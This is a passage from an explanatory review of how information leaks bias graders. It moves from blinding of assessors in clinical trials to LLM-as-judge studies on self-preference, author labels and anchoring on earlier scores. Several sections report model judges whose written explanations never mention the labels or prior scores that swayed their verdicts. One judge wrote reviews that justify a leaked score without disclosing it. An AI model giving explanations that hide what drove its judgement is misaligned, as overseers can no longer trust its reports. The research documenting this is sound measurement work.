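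In the 12 trials with data on agreement, the blinded and unblinded assessors gave the same verdict on a median of 78% of patients. Most of their disagreements had no net effect on the result. Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated that changing the verdicts on a median of 2.5 patients per trial, or about 3% of those assessed, would make the two estimates of the treatment effect equal. In the multiple sclerosis trial, changing the verdict on two of 140 patients would have been enough. That trial's ratio of odds ratios was 0.81, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.61, so on a binary outcome it provides little evidence of bias by itself.

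### Comparisons between trials

Most research on blinding compares different trials. A meta-analysis combines trials of the same treatment for the same condition, some with blinded assessors and some without. Researchers can compare the two kinds within each meta-analysis and then average the results over many meta-analyses. Page and colleagues pooled four studies that did this and found a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.13. On average, trials with unblinded assessors reported almost exactly the same effects as trials with blinded ones.

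A larger study with only subjective outcomes also found no average effect, so the earlier studies' result doesn't seem to come from their mixing subjective outcomes with objective ones. An assessor recording whether a patient is alive has very little to judge, and many such outcomes would dilute any bias in the others.

That study, known as MetaBLIND, is *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020). It drew on 142 meta-analyses with 1,153 trials and looked separately at the blinding of patients, healthcare providers and assessors. For assessors, the researchers used 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials, all with outcomes that required some judgement. The ratio of odds ratios was again 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. When the researchers grouped outcomes by subjectivity, the ratio was 0.94 for the least subjective,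 such as heart rate, 1.05 for the middle group and 1.10 for the most subjective, such as scores on a depression scale. If unblinded assessors favour new treatments and have more freedom with subjective outcomes, the ratio should have fallen as subjectivity increased. All three intervals were wide and included 1, so the rise may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that subjectivity explains the disagreement.

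The within-trial evidence on subjectivity is also weaker than one might expect. In the 2012 review, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones. The difference was in the expected direction, but the trend across trials was not significant (p = 0.27).

### Why the two kinds of comparison disagree

Trials that differ in blinding also differ in other ways that can affect their results. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment. Poor concealment seemed to exaggerate treatment effects by about 10%, so unblinded trials should have reported larger effects even if their assessors were unbiased. Moustgaard and colleagues therefore expected such differences to make blinding look more important than it is. Adjusting for them barely changed the result. An unmeasured difference could still have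 hidden a real bias if it worked the other way, for example if hospitals that could afford blinded assessors also delivered the treatments better.

MetaBLIND's researchers probably also put some trials in the wrong group. They contacted some authors whose reports were unclear, but they counted a trial as unblinded if its report never mentioned blinding or a placebo. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined trials from four leading medical journals in which at least some of the people involved knew the treatment. Of the 125 trials whose outcomes needed an assessor, 26% reported that the assessor was blinded and 51% didn't say.

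Such mistakes pull the ratio towards 1. If a quarter of the trials in each group belonged in the other, a true ratio of 0.64 would appear as about 0.80. About a third of each group would have to be misclassified for it to appear as 0.86, the lower end of MetaBLIND's interval. That seems like a lot, so misclassification is probably only part of the explanation.

The 2012 review and MetaBLIND also covered different kinds of trials. In the 2012 review, 15 of the 21 trials tested surgery or another procedure, whereas MetaBLIND classed only one of its 46 meta-analyses on assessors as surgical. Researchers may also be more likely to use both blinded and unblinded assessors when they suspect a bias. The 2012 review included four trials whose reports focused on comparing the assessors. Their results didn't differ significantly from those of the other 17, but four trials are too few to rule out a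 difference.

Selection could also affect comparisons between trials. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The impact of blinding on trial results* that researchers are more careful to blind assessors when the outcome is easy to bias. The unblinded trials would then be those in which blinding matters least. This is consistent with *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, a review in which all 18 trials with assessor-rated outcomes reported blinded assessors. Kahan and colleagues found no such pattern in general medicine. Blinding was about as common for instrument readings (30%) as for ratings (24%), and depended more on who did the assessing. Independent assessors were blinded in 71% of trials, and patients' own carers or physicians in 24%.

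The estimates of 0.64 and 1.01 are also less contradictory than they look. The interval for binary outcomes in the within-trial review extends up to 0.96, and MetaBLIND's extends down to 0.86, so an average exaggeration of 4% to 14% would be consistent with both.

### Later meta-analyses

Pitre and colleagues combined the evidence from 47 studies of blinding, including MetaBLIND. For binary outcomes, three studies compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials, 83 trials in all. The pooled ratio of odds ratios was 0.86, with an interval from 0.81 to 0.92. This bias is much smaller than the one the 2012 review found, and the estimate is more precise. If a dressing had no effect and the control group had 50 failures per 100 patients, an assessor with this bias would count about 46 per 100 in the treatment group, compared with about 39 under the 2012 estimate.

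Pitre and colleagues pooled 12 studies in their main analysis of assessor blinding and got 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96). Only one study adjusted its estimate for other differences between the trials, and it got 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22). That estimate is based on 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials, the same numbers as in MetaBLIND, so it isn't new evidence against a bias. Pitre and colleagues had moderate confidence in the within-trial result, low confidence in the main analysis and very low confidence in the adjusted estimate.

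Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, surveyed 41 studies and reached a firmer conclusion. For subjective outcomes, they estimated a ratio of 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) and rated the evidence as high-certainty. Both teams summarised existing studies on the same question, so their results shouldn't count as independent confirmations. They agree that unblinded assessors tend to exaggerate treatment effects, and the within-trial design is the better reason to believe it. The average size of the bias is much less certain, with estimates from 14% to 36% depending on which trials the researchers include.

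Even a precise average would be a poor guide to a particular assessor's bias. In the 2012 review, the ratios for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, though some of that spread is chance. Hróbjartsson and colleagues think the average combines fairly neutral assessors with others who had strong expectations and were much more biased. They advise against using it to correct the results of an unblinded trial, because the size and direction of the bias in that trial cannot be predicted. They also cite comparisons of blinded and unblinded observers that suggest a similar bias in cancer staging, tests of surgical skill and laboratory neurophysiology.

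## Telling the grader who or what produced the answer

Information about who or what wrote an answer can bias the judge grading it, just as information about a patient's treatment can bias an assessor in a clinical trial. Models sometimes grade their own answers, so researchers have paid particular attention to self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own work higher than the work deserves.

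A judge may rate its own answers highly because they are better, because it favours the wording or opinions they tend to contain, or because it responds to a label in the prompt that identifies the author. Only the effect of the label is a leak, but a judge that favours its own wording can also produce a false correlation between authorship and quality.

### Self-preference in judges blind to the author

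Ansari and colleagues, in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. If the seven put an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it put it third, that model's bias is one position. All the judges rank the same answer, so its quality cancels out. A simple count of wins would not separate bias from quality. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the panel as a whole also ranked them first.

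All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions. The bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the other judges' rankings can also be wrong. A model that rates a certain drug as the best choice will recommend it and later approve of the answer that recommends it, and it may be right even when the other seven disagree.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison by having models choose ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. They gave ten models a pool of 200 story constraints, each a sentence describing an event, a style, a character or a setting. Each model chose 20 as the most useful for writing one story, and did so 30 times, for a total of 300 selections. The selections still reflected the models' preferences, and a simple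 classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

In the first experiment, the same ten models graded the selections without being told who had made them. Each judge graded all 300 selections three times, for 9,000 runs in total, giving scores from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how much the constraints depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story would be worth telling). Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than the others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, with 4.88 for its own and 3.79 for the rest, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best.

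To separate self-preference from quality, Chae and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates adjustments for groups of related scores along with the effect of interest:

score = β₀ + β_S × own + judge + selector + selection + error

Here "own" is 1 when a judge grades its own selection and 0 otherwise. The judge term accounts for differences in how strict the judges are, and the selector term for differences in how well the models select. The selection term accounts for the 30 scores of any one selection being related. β_S is therefore how many more points a judge gives its own selections than its strictness and their usual quality would predict.

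With all ten judges, self-preference (β_S) was still 0.18 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23) after controlling for quality. It disappeared when the researchers excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which each gave almost every selection one of only one or two scores. β_S then fell to 0.003 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). The only remaining effect was on originality, where judges marked their own selections down by 0.13 points.

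Neither of these two judges scored its own selections very differently from the rest. They probably mattered so much because the regression assumes that every judge gives weak selections lower scores. If a judge gives nearly everything the same score and its own selections happen to be weak, those selections score higher than the regression predicts, and the difference counts as self-preference.

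In a further check, the researchers kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them. The average was still 0.18, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44. So the experiment gives little evidence that judges in general prefer their own selections, but it can't rule out a moderate preference, and individual judges seem to differ a good deal. The contrast with the medical answers only tentatively suggests that wording matters, because the two studies used different tasks and measures, and tests of self-preference can produce false positives when judges are unsure which answer is better.

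### The effect of the label alone

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had made each selection, and half the time this was false. For each judge they formed 40 pairs, each with one selection by the judge and one by another model. The judge's blind scores for the two had to be within 0.25 points on average and within one point on each quality. The judge graded every selection separately, once with a prompt calling it "your own selection" and once with a prompt attributing it to "another language model".

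The paper gives the number of runs as 40 pairs × 10 judges × 4 conditions × 3 repetitions, or 4,800. The four conditions are the two selections in each pair, each graded under two labels, so this total already includes both selections.

The average scores depended almost entirely on the label:

| Who made the selection | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
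| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The regression for this experiment has three coefficients of interest, which can be read off the table:

- β_L is the effect of the label. Relabelling another model's selection as the judge's own raised its score from 4.48 to 4.91, or by 0.43 points.
- β_A is the effect of the actual source. With both labelled as another model's work, the judge's own selections scored 4.50 and the others 4.48, a difference of 0.02.
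- β_LA shows whether the label has a different effect on selections the judge really made. It raised those by 0.42 points and the others by 0.43, so β_LA is −0.01.

Only β_L was statistically significant, both for the average score and for each of the four qualities. The tiny β_A mainly confirms that the matching worked, because the researchers had chosen pairs that the judge already scored alike, so it is not further evidence against self-preference. β_L doesn't depend on the matching, since it compares the same selections under two labels.

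All ten judges gave higher scores under the label "your own selection", with gaps from 0.19 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.65 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The published interval for β_L, 0.39 to 0.47, assumes the label affects every judge equally. Treating the ten as a sample of possible judges widens the interval to roughly 0.31 to 0.55.

Compared with the blind scores, the gap arose in three ways. Six judges raised selections labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised selections labelled as their own, by 0.28 and 0.44 points, but did not lower the others. GPT-5.5 left selections labelled as its own almost unchanged and lowered the others by 0.34 points. A judge can therefore favour its own work in a comparison without inflating that work's score.

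The labels named no model, which avoids a problem in earlier work. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 grade one another's blog posts with no labels, true labels and false labels. Chae and colleagues point out that the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. Claude therefore appeared to favour itself and Gemini to mark itself down, but both may have been responding to the names' reputations.

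Real names had little effect on self-preference in the medical study. For 200 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues told the judges who had written each answer, and the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. A model's name may be a weaker cue than the words "your own", since the judge may not recognise the name as its own. Names may still have affected the rankings, because the measure would miss any effect of reputation that the judges share. If a famous name moved an answer up one place in every judge's ranking, the rank its author gave it and the other judges' average would both change by one, and the difference between them would stay the same.

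### People who are told what they are using

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that both people and model judges trusted the same information more when its label named a human author instead of an AI. They also tracked people's eye movements and measured the models' attention weights, which determine how much each part of a prompt contributes to the model's calculations. People relied heavily on the label, and the models' attention was denser on the label than on the text it described. The effect of labels on both people and models varies by task. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels biased people's judgements of fallacious arguments more than they biased models' judgements.

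In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito and colleagues studied people who had used a model themselves. They gave each of 162 participants one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. A web page introduced the model with a name, a release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, described a more capable model from the same family for another third ("oversold"), and described a less capable one for the rest ("undersold"). Participants then worked with the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

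Before using the model, oversold participants rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average and undersold participants at 4.79, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31 between the two descriptions and the rating. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use differed less, at 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5. The paper's account of the procedure places this survey before the web page, which would mean the page couldn't have caused the difference. This is presumably a mistake, since the page comes first in the rest of the paper.

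The gap narrowed with use but did not close. Morabito and colleagues report how much each group's ratings changed but not the final ratings, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear. It is unlikely to be due to better models in the oversold group. Oversold participants used weaker models on average, because the strongest models can't be oversold and the weakest can't be undersold.

The description also changed how some participants worked. On the acronym task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, while undersold participants built more on the model's suggestions. Their later ratings may therefore reflect different experiences with the model as well as different expectations. Participants' reports of how far the model had met their expectations predicted the change in their ratings well, but the quality of the finished work did not. Because participants supplied both the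 reports and the ratings, an overall impression could explain some of that relationship.

The researchers had GPT-5 score the quality of the finished work without telling it the description or the model used. Scores rose by 0.44 standard deviations for each step up in the model's capability. The estimated effect of the description was 0.14 standard deviations, which was not significant. Its p-value of 0.276 implies a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.4, so a moderate effect on quality remains possible.

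GPT-5 was also a weak grader for two of the three tasks. Its scores correlated at 0.30 with the average of three human raters, and the raters' scores correlated at 0.30 with one another. These figures are not directly comparable, though the researchers treat them as if they were, because the average of three raters contains less random error than a single rater's scores. A fourth rater as reliable as the other three should correlate with their average at about 0.41. The table gives the figures for each task.

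| Task | GPT-5 and the raters' average | Expected for a fourth rater |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Message to an employer | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | 0.33 |

GPT-5 therefore agreed least with people on the acronyms, where the description had changed participants' behaviour the most. Random scoring error could have hidden a small effect on the quality of the acronyms, although the same scores showed the differences between models on that task.

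### Labels that the judge's explanation doesn't mention

Many judges explain their scores, and reading those explanations might reveal a leak. Marioriyad and colleagues tested this in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Six judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, choosing the better text in each pair and giving a reason. The prompt ended with an invented label for each text, such as "written by a human author" for one and "generated by a large language model" for the other. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

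They measured how much the labels changed how often the judge chose the first text. For GPT-4o the shift was 16 points, as it would be if the judge chose the first story 58 times out of 100 when that story had the human label and 42 times when it had the model label. Changes in opposite directions cancel in this measure, so the share of verdicts that changed could be larger. The table averages the results for stories over the six judges.

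| Labels on the two stories | Average shift towards the first label | Range across judges | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educated or uneducated author | 41 points | 8 to 74 | 5% |
| Written in 2025 or in 1950 | 28 points | 9 to 71 | 1% |
| Human author or language model | 22 points | 7 to 45 | 0.3% |

Judges also tended to prefer texts labelled as the work of older authors. Labels for gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction. On factual questions, GPT-4o's choices shifted 18 points toward answers labelled as an expert's over answers from an unknown source, compared with 7 points when the label said only that the author was human. With 100 pairs, a shift of 6 or 7 points in a single judge could easily be chance. All six judges preferred stories with the human label, which is more convincing.

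A researcher who wants to know whether experts write better explanations can't rely on a judge that gives experts the benefit of the doubt, because it may score their explanations higher even when they are no better. One could still defend some of these preferences, since experts tend to know more, and a grader who can't tell which of two explanations is correct might reasonably trust the expert's.

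The judges' explanations were a poor guide to their behaviour. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points towards stories labelled as new, but its explanations never mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual answers, although that label shifted its choices by only 3 points. Searching the explanations for mentions of the label would have missed the large effect on Claude 3 Haiku and flagged a probably small one on Qwen3-235B. A researcher also could not check a judge's explanations on one task and rely on them in another. Gemma 3 27B cited the date in 46% of its explanations for factual answers and in none for stories, although the date shifted its choices by 37 and 31 points respectively.

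This may be partly because the prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, so the judge had already chosen when it produced the explanation. Judges that reason at length before giving a verdict might mention labels more often. The six judges in this experiment are also old by now, and the size of their shifts may not apply to current models, though the newer judges in the experiment by Chae and colleagues still responded to labels. An explanation that doesn't mention the author is therefore not evidence that the author's name had no effect.

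### What a label does to a study of authorship

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new model writes better story plans than an older one, and she uses the new model as the judge. Their plans are equally good. Her prompt correctly labels each plan as the judge's own or another model's, so any effect of the label on the scores will look like a difference in quality.

In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, for example, the label raised scores for dimensionality by 0.57 points. The standard deviation of those scores was about 1.6, so *d* is about 0.36. By the conversion given earlier, the false correlation between authorship and quality is about 0.18. With 100 plans, half from each model, the researcher would get a significant result about 41% of the time, and with 200 plans about 70%.

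Those figures are probably too low for a study with a single judge. The standard deviation of 1.6 comes from ten judges together, and part of it is there only because some judges are stricter than others. Using the judges' average blind scores to remove that part leaves a standard deviation of about 1.3. The false correlation is then about 0.22, and a study of 200 plans would produce a false positive about 87% of the time.

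The same problem affects comparisons of human and model authors. A shift of 16 points between the two ways of labelling means the text labelled as human wins 58% of comparisons, averaged over both labellings. If GPT-4o showed the same shift in a study of 200 equally good pairs with true labels, a researcher would find human authors significantly better about 60% of the time. With Gemma 3 27B, whose shift was 45 points, human authors would win about 72% of comparisons, and the researcher would almost always find them significantly better.

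Removing the labels would eliminate these false results. But if the graded material is prose and the judge wrote some of it, self-preference could still produce a correlation, because the judge may favour its own style. Ansari and colleagues found this self-preference in judges that were not told who the author was.

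## Showing the judge an earlier or an expected score

Some prompts include the score a text has already received or the score it ought to receive. Software that has a model revise an answer until it passes may keep the last score in the record it sends to the judge. A researcher may also add a target range, hoping that the judge will use the scale as people do.

Anchoring is the tendency of a grader's judgment to shift toward a number the grader has just seen. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They guessed 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65.

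### A failing score from an earlier round

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models grade 20 texts, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 had written the texts to be competent but not exceptional. The judges scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, using the three prompts described earlier: one with no history, one that called the text a revision, and one that also gave an attempt number and a "prior score". The researchers drew the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99. They kept it below the pass mark because they had in mind a system in which answers that pass are not judged again.

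Each judge graded each text 100 times with each prompt at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the prompt that included the failing score with the prompt that had no history.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Cohen's *d* | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
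| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

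Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though for two of them the interval only just excludes zero. The last two changes in pass rate could be due to chance. The intervals are correctly computed by resampling the 20 texts rather than the calls, because grading one text a hundred times measures the effect on that text precisely but gives no information about other texts.

Claude's scores fell furthest in points, but Llama-3.2-3B's fell furthest relative to their spread, which is what matters for a correlation test. Suppose a researcher has GPT-4.1 grade 100 equally good answers, half presented as first attempts and half as revisions with a failing score in the prompt. By the conversion given earlier, a *d* of 0.67 corresponds to a false correlation of about 0.32, and she would find the revisions significantly worse about 90% of the time.

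In a system that revises answers until they pass, the lower pass rates make an answer that has failed once more likely to fail again, even if it is now good enough. The system would then run more rounds of revision, and someone reading its log would conclude that revising doesn't help much.

The size of the shift depended on the task. Averaged over the judges, scores fell by 0.34 points for factual answers, 0.32 for summaries and 0.28 for creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code review. Being easier to check against firm criteria doesn't seem to explain the small drop for code review, because factual answers are also easier to check this way and had the largest drop.

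The failing score lowered averages even when they had room to rise, so the many texts that scored close to 5 without any history don't explain the result. In 60 combinations of judge and text, the average score without any history was at least 3.0 and below 4.5. The failing score lowered 50 of those averages, and the mean change was −0.23.

A more serious limit is that the third prompt also added an attempt number and rearranged the other details, so the earlier score may not be responsible for the whole shift. Kapetanovic and colleagues say that separating these effects would take a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score. Also, because every earlier score was a fail, the experiment can't show whether the judge was pulled towards the number or generally marks down work that has failed before, though either would be a leak because the text never changed.

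### Whether the size of the number matters

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 one piece of creative writing with a prior score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9, and measured the probabilities it assigned to the first digit of its own score. With no history in the prompt, it gave 5 a probability of 93% and 4 a probability of 7%. With a prior score, it gave 4 a probability of almost 100%, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt only called the text a revision, and 4.36 with a prior score.

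Kapetanovic and colleagues call this response threshold-like because the drop depended on whether the prompt contained a failing score and hardly at all on how low that score was. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern more weakly, and two larger Llama models barely responded to the prior score on the texts tested.

GPT-4.1 didn't always respond this way. When it graded a summary, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.27 points. A straight line fitted to those results gives a drop of about 0.8 points after a prior score of 1.0 and almost no drop after 3.9. The same judge can therefore respond to prior scores in a threshold-like way on one text and gradually on another.

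The difference matters to anyone who correlates scores from successive rounds. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether answers that start out well also end up well after revision. She has a model revise 100 answers, and a judge scores them before and after. In fact, the quality of a revised answer has nothing to do with the first score. If the judge sees the first score and has a graded response of 0.27 points per point, the two rounds will correlate at about 0.26. (This assumes that first-round scores have the same spread as second-round scores would have without the leak.)

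With a threshold-like response, the correlation depends on which prompts include a score. If all of them include a failing score, every answer loses the same amount and the correlation stays at zero. The researcher might conclude that the first score had no influence, although all her second-round scores are too low. But if half the answers failed the first round and the software copies only failing scores into the next prompt, only the answers with low first scores lose points. If the drop is as large as GPT-4.1's average drop and the first-round scores follow a bell curve, the false correlation is about 0.25.

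*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) tested high scores as well as low ones. Llama-3.1-8B graded 98 health research papers from 1 to 4, and each prompt included a score that a specialised model had supposedly already given the paper. The judge graded every paper with each of the four possible scores in the prompt, so the supplied score had no relation to the paper's quality. Its correlation with the judge's score, which was 0.32 and rose to 0.37 in a wider set of runs, was therefore entirely due to the supplied score leaking into the judge's grade.

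Preiss and Yang stress that the judge did not simply copy the supplied score, since it gave the same score in only 32% of cases. A judge that ignored the supplied score would match it in 25% of cases. They also told the judge to treat the supplied score as a "Bayesian prior" and to depart from it only on substantial evidence. The judge was therefore partly following instructions, and a score that the prompt merely mentions might have less effect.

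The judge's written reviews changed along with its scores. In some cases, the judge first scored a paper below the human reference score, then raised its score to agree when the prompt included the reference score. Its new reviews of those papers devoted a larger share of their sentences to strengths. A reader of such a review would find reasons for the new score but no sign that it came from the prompt.

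### A second check that sees the first verdict

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels instead of scores, using 441 messages from a company's system for checking marketing campaigns. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting away from the approved campaign, or prohibited. An older model had labelled 222 of the messages incorrectly and 219 correctly.

GPT-4.1 rechecked the 222 messages that the older model had mislabelled. It corrected 48 of them when the prompt contained no history and 51 when the prompt called the message a resubmission or revision. When the prompt included the older model's wrong label, it corrected only 25, 48% fewer than with no history. For the other 219 messages, the researchers presented one of the two wrong labels, picked at random, as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these correctly without any history. It switched to the false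 label on 17 of those 167 (10.18%), and its accuracy on the 219 messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

Every label that GPT-4.1 saw in this experiment was wrong. In real use, about half would have been right, and those would presumably have steered it towards the correct answer. So the experiment doesn't show that hiding the older model's labels would make the system more accurate overall.

It does show that a second verdict is not an independent check if the judge has seen the first. On the messages the older model had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 agreed with the wrong label 66% of the time without seeing it and 82% of the time after seeing it. A researcher who used agreement between the two models to check labels would count those extra agreements as confirmation. The models' errors have become dependent, because the first model's mistake is now a cause of the second's.

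### Step-by-step reasoning and a warning

The researchers tried adding two instructions to the judge's prompt. One was to analyse the text against each criterion before scoring it. The other was to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and anything else about revisions. With each version of the prompt, GPT-4.1 graded one summary 100 times with no history and 400 times with a prior score.

| Prompt | Mean score, no history | Mean score, prior score shown | Difference | Change per point of prior score |
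|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

The warning did not reduce the total drop, and step-by-step analysis increased it by about half. The warning did stop the new score from depending on the size of the old one, so the response became threshold-like instead of graded. That would help the researcher who correlates two rounds, as long as every second-round prompt contains a failing score. Her false correlation would fall from 0.26 to about zero, whereas step-by-step analysis would raise it to about 0.45. But if she compared first attempts with revisions, the warning would leave the bias as large as before.

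The warning worked better on the marketing messages. With it, GPT-4.1 was right on 74.4% of the 219 messages whether or not the prompt included a false label, although the interval for the change extends about five points either way. It switched to the false label on 7 of the 163 messages it had got right, or 4.3%. With step-by-step analysis, it switched on 20 of 149, or 13.4%. A warning that works on one task therefore can't be relied on for another without testing. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving the earlier score out of the prompt where the workflow allows it.

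### Human reviewers who know an earlier verdict

Conference reviewers sometimes learn that another conference has rejected a paper. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of this knowledge in a randomised trial with 133 novice reviewers and 19 machine-learning papers. About half of the reviewers were told, in a checklist on the first page, that a leading conference had rejected the paper. These reviewers scored the same papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than the others did (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30). They saw no earlier score, so news of a failure can lower a grade even without a number as an anchor.

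Stelmakh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, who had medical researchers score grant applications and then showed them made-up scores from other reviewers. About 47% of the researchers changed their score, and all but one of those moved it towards the made-up scores. Grant reviewers usually have to reach a consensus, though, so some may have been compromising rather than changing their minds.

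People may be less influenced by their own earlier scores. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) gave 108 researchers a fake paper whose main results were in an animated graph. One group saw the graph frozen on a frame with much weaker results. After these reviewers scored the paper, the experimenters blamed a technical fault, showed them the working graph and let them revise their scores. The frozen graph had lowered the first scores, but the revised scores did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who had seen the working graph from the start.

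This is evidence against strong anchoring, but the trial could easily have missed a weaker effect. Reviewers in the group with the frozen graph at first scored the paper's evaluation only moderately lower than the other reviewers did. If they had kept half of that difference, a trial of this size would have detected it only about a third of the time.

### An expected score taken from the comparison group

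In Zhang and colleagues' study of animated triangles, the number in the prompt was an expected score. The study was about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, want or can see. Judges scored each description of a clip from 0 to 5 for intention and from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the scene.

An audit of the judges' prompt found three layers of information about each clip, on top of the scoring rubric:

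| Layer | Example | Did the human raters in the original research have it? | In the final prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of clip | Theory of mind, goal-directed or random | Yes | Yes |
| Script | The large triangle coaxes the small one out of a box | Yes | Yes |
| Expected score | Intention: 4 to 5 | No | No |

The expected score came from the average of 4.3 that typical adults had received on the theory-of-mind clips, and the models were compared with that same average. The more closely the judge follows the expected score, the more circular the comparison becomes. Suppose a judge moves each score a fraction w of the way from what the description deserves to the human average. The measured gap between models and people is then 1 − w times the real gap. With w = 0.5, half the gap disappears, and with w = 1, every model matches the human average, whatever it wrote.

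When Zhang and colleagues had the descriptions rescored without the expected score, the models' average for intention on the theory-of-mind clips fell from 2.46 to 2.31, which implies a w of about 0.08. In a second version of the test, where the still frames from each clip were not numbered, the average fell from 2.33 to 2.25, which implies a w of about 0.04. So the judges' scores depended much more on the descriptions than on the expected score.

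The main conclusion was that models attribute less intention to the triangles than typical adults do. The expected score pulled the models' scores up towards the adults' average, so the gap was slightly wider without it. It was partly luck that this bias worked against the conclusion. If the reported result had been that models describe the clips much as people do, the same line in the prompt would have helped to produce it, and a larger w could have produced all of it.

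The bias slightly strengthened one of the paper's claims, however. The researchers also compared the models with a group of autistic adults, whose average for intention was 2.9, and measured the models' distance from each group on both scores together. With the expected score in the prompt, the models' average was 3.1 times closer to the autistic adults than to the typical adults. Without it, the average was still 2.9 times closer. The abstract still says "more than three times closer", which fits only the scores that the researchers discarded.

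In the final version, the judges were still given the type of clip. Intention scores averaged 2.31 on the theory-of-mind clips, 1.97 on the goal-directed clips and 0.92 on the random ones. Some of these differences could come from the label, because a judge told that a clip is supposed to involve persuasion or mockery may give a vague description of it a higher intention score. Comparisons between models are safer, because every model's description of a clip came with the same label. The researchers did not rescore the descriptions without the label.

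Preiss and Yang put the human score in the prompt to find out whether a correct hint would improve a judge's scores and reviews. When the prompt included the human reference score, Llama-3.1-405B's exact agreement with that reference rose from 64% to 84%. This is a reasonable test of how judges use a hint, but the higher figure isn't evidence that the judge is good at assessing papers, since the prompt contained the answer.

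### Hiding one judge's scores from another

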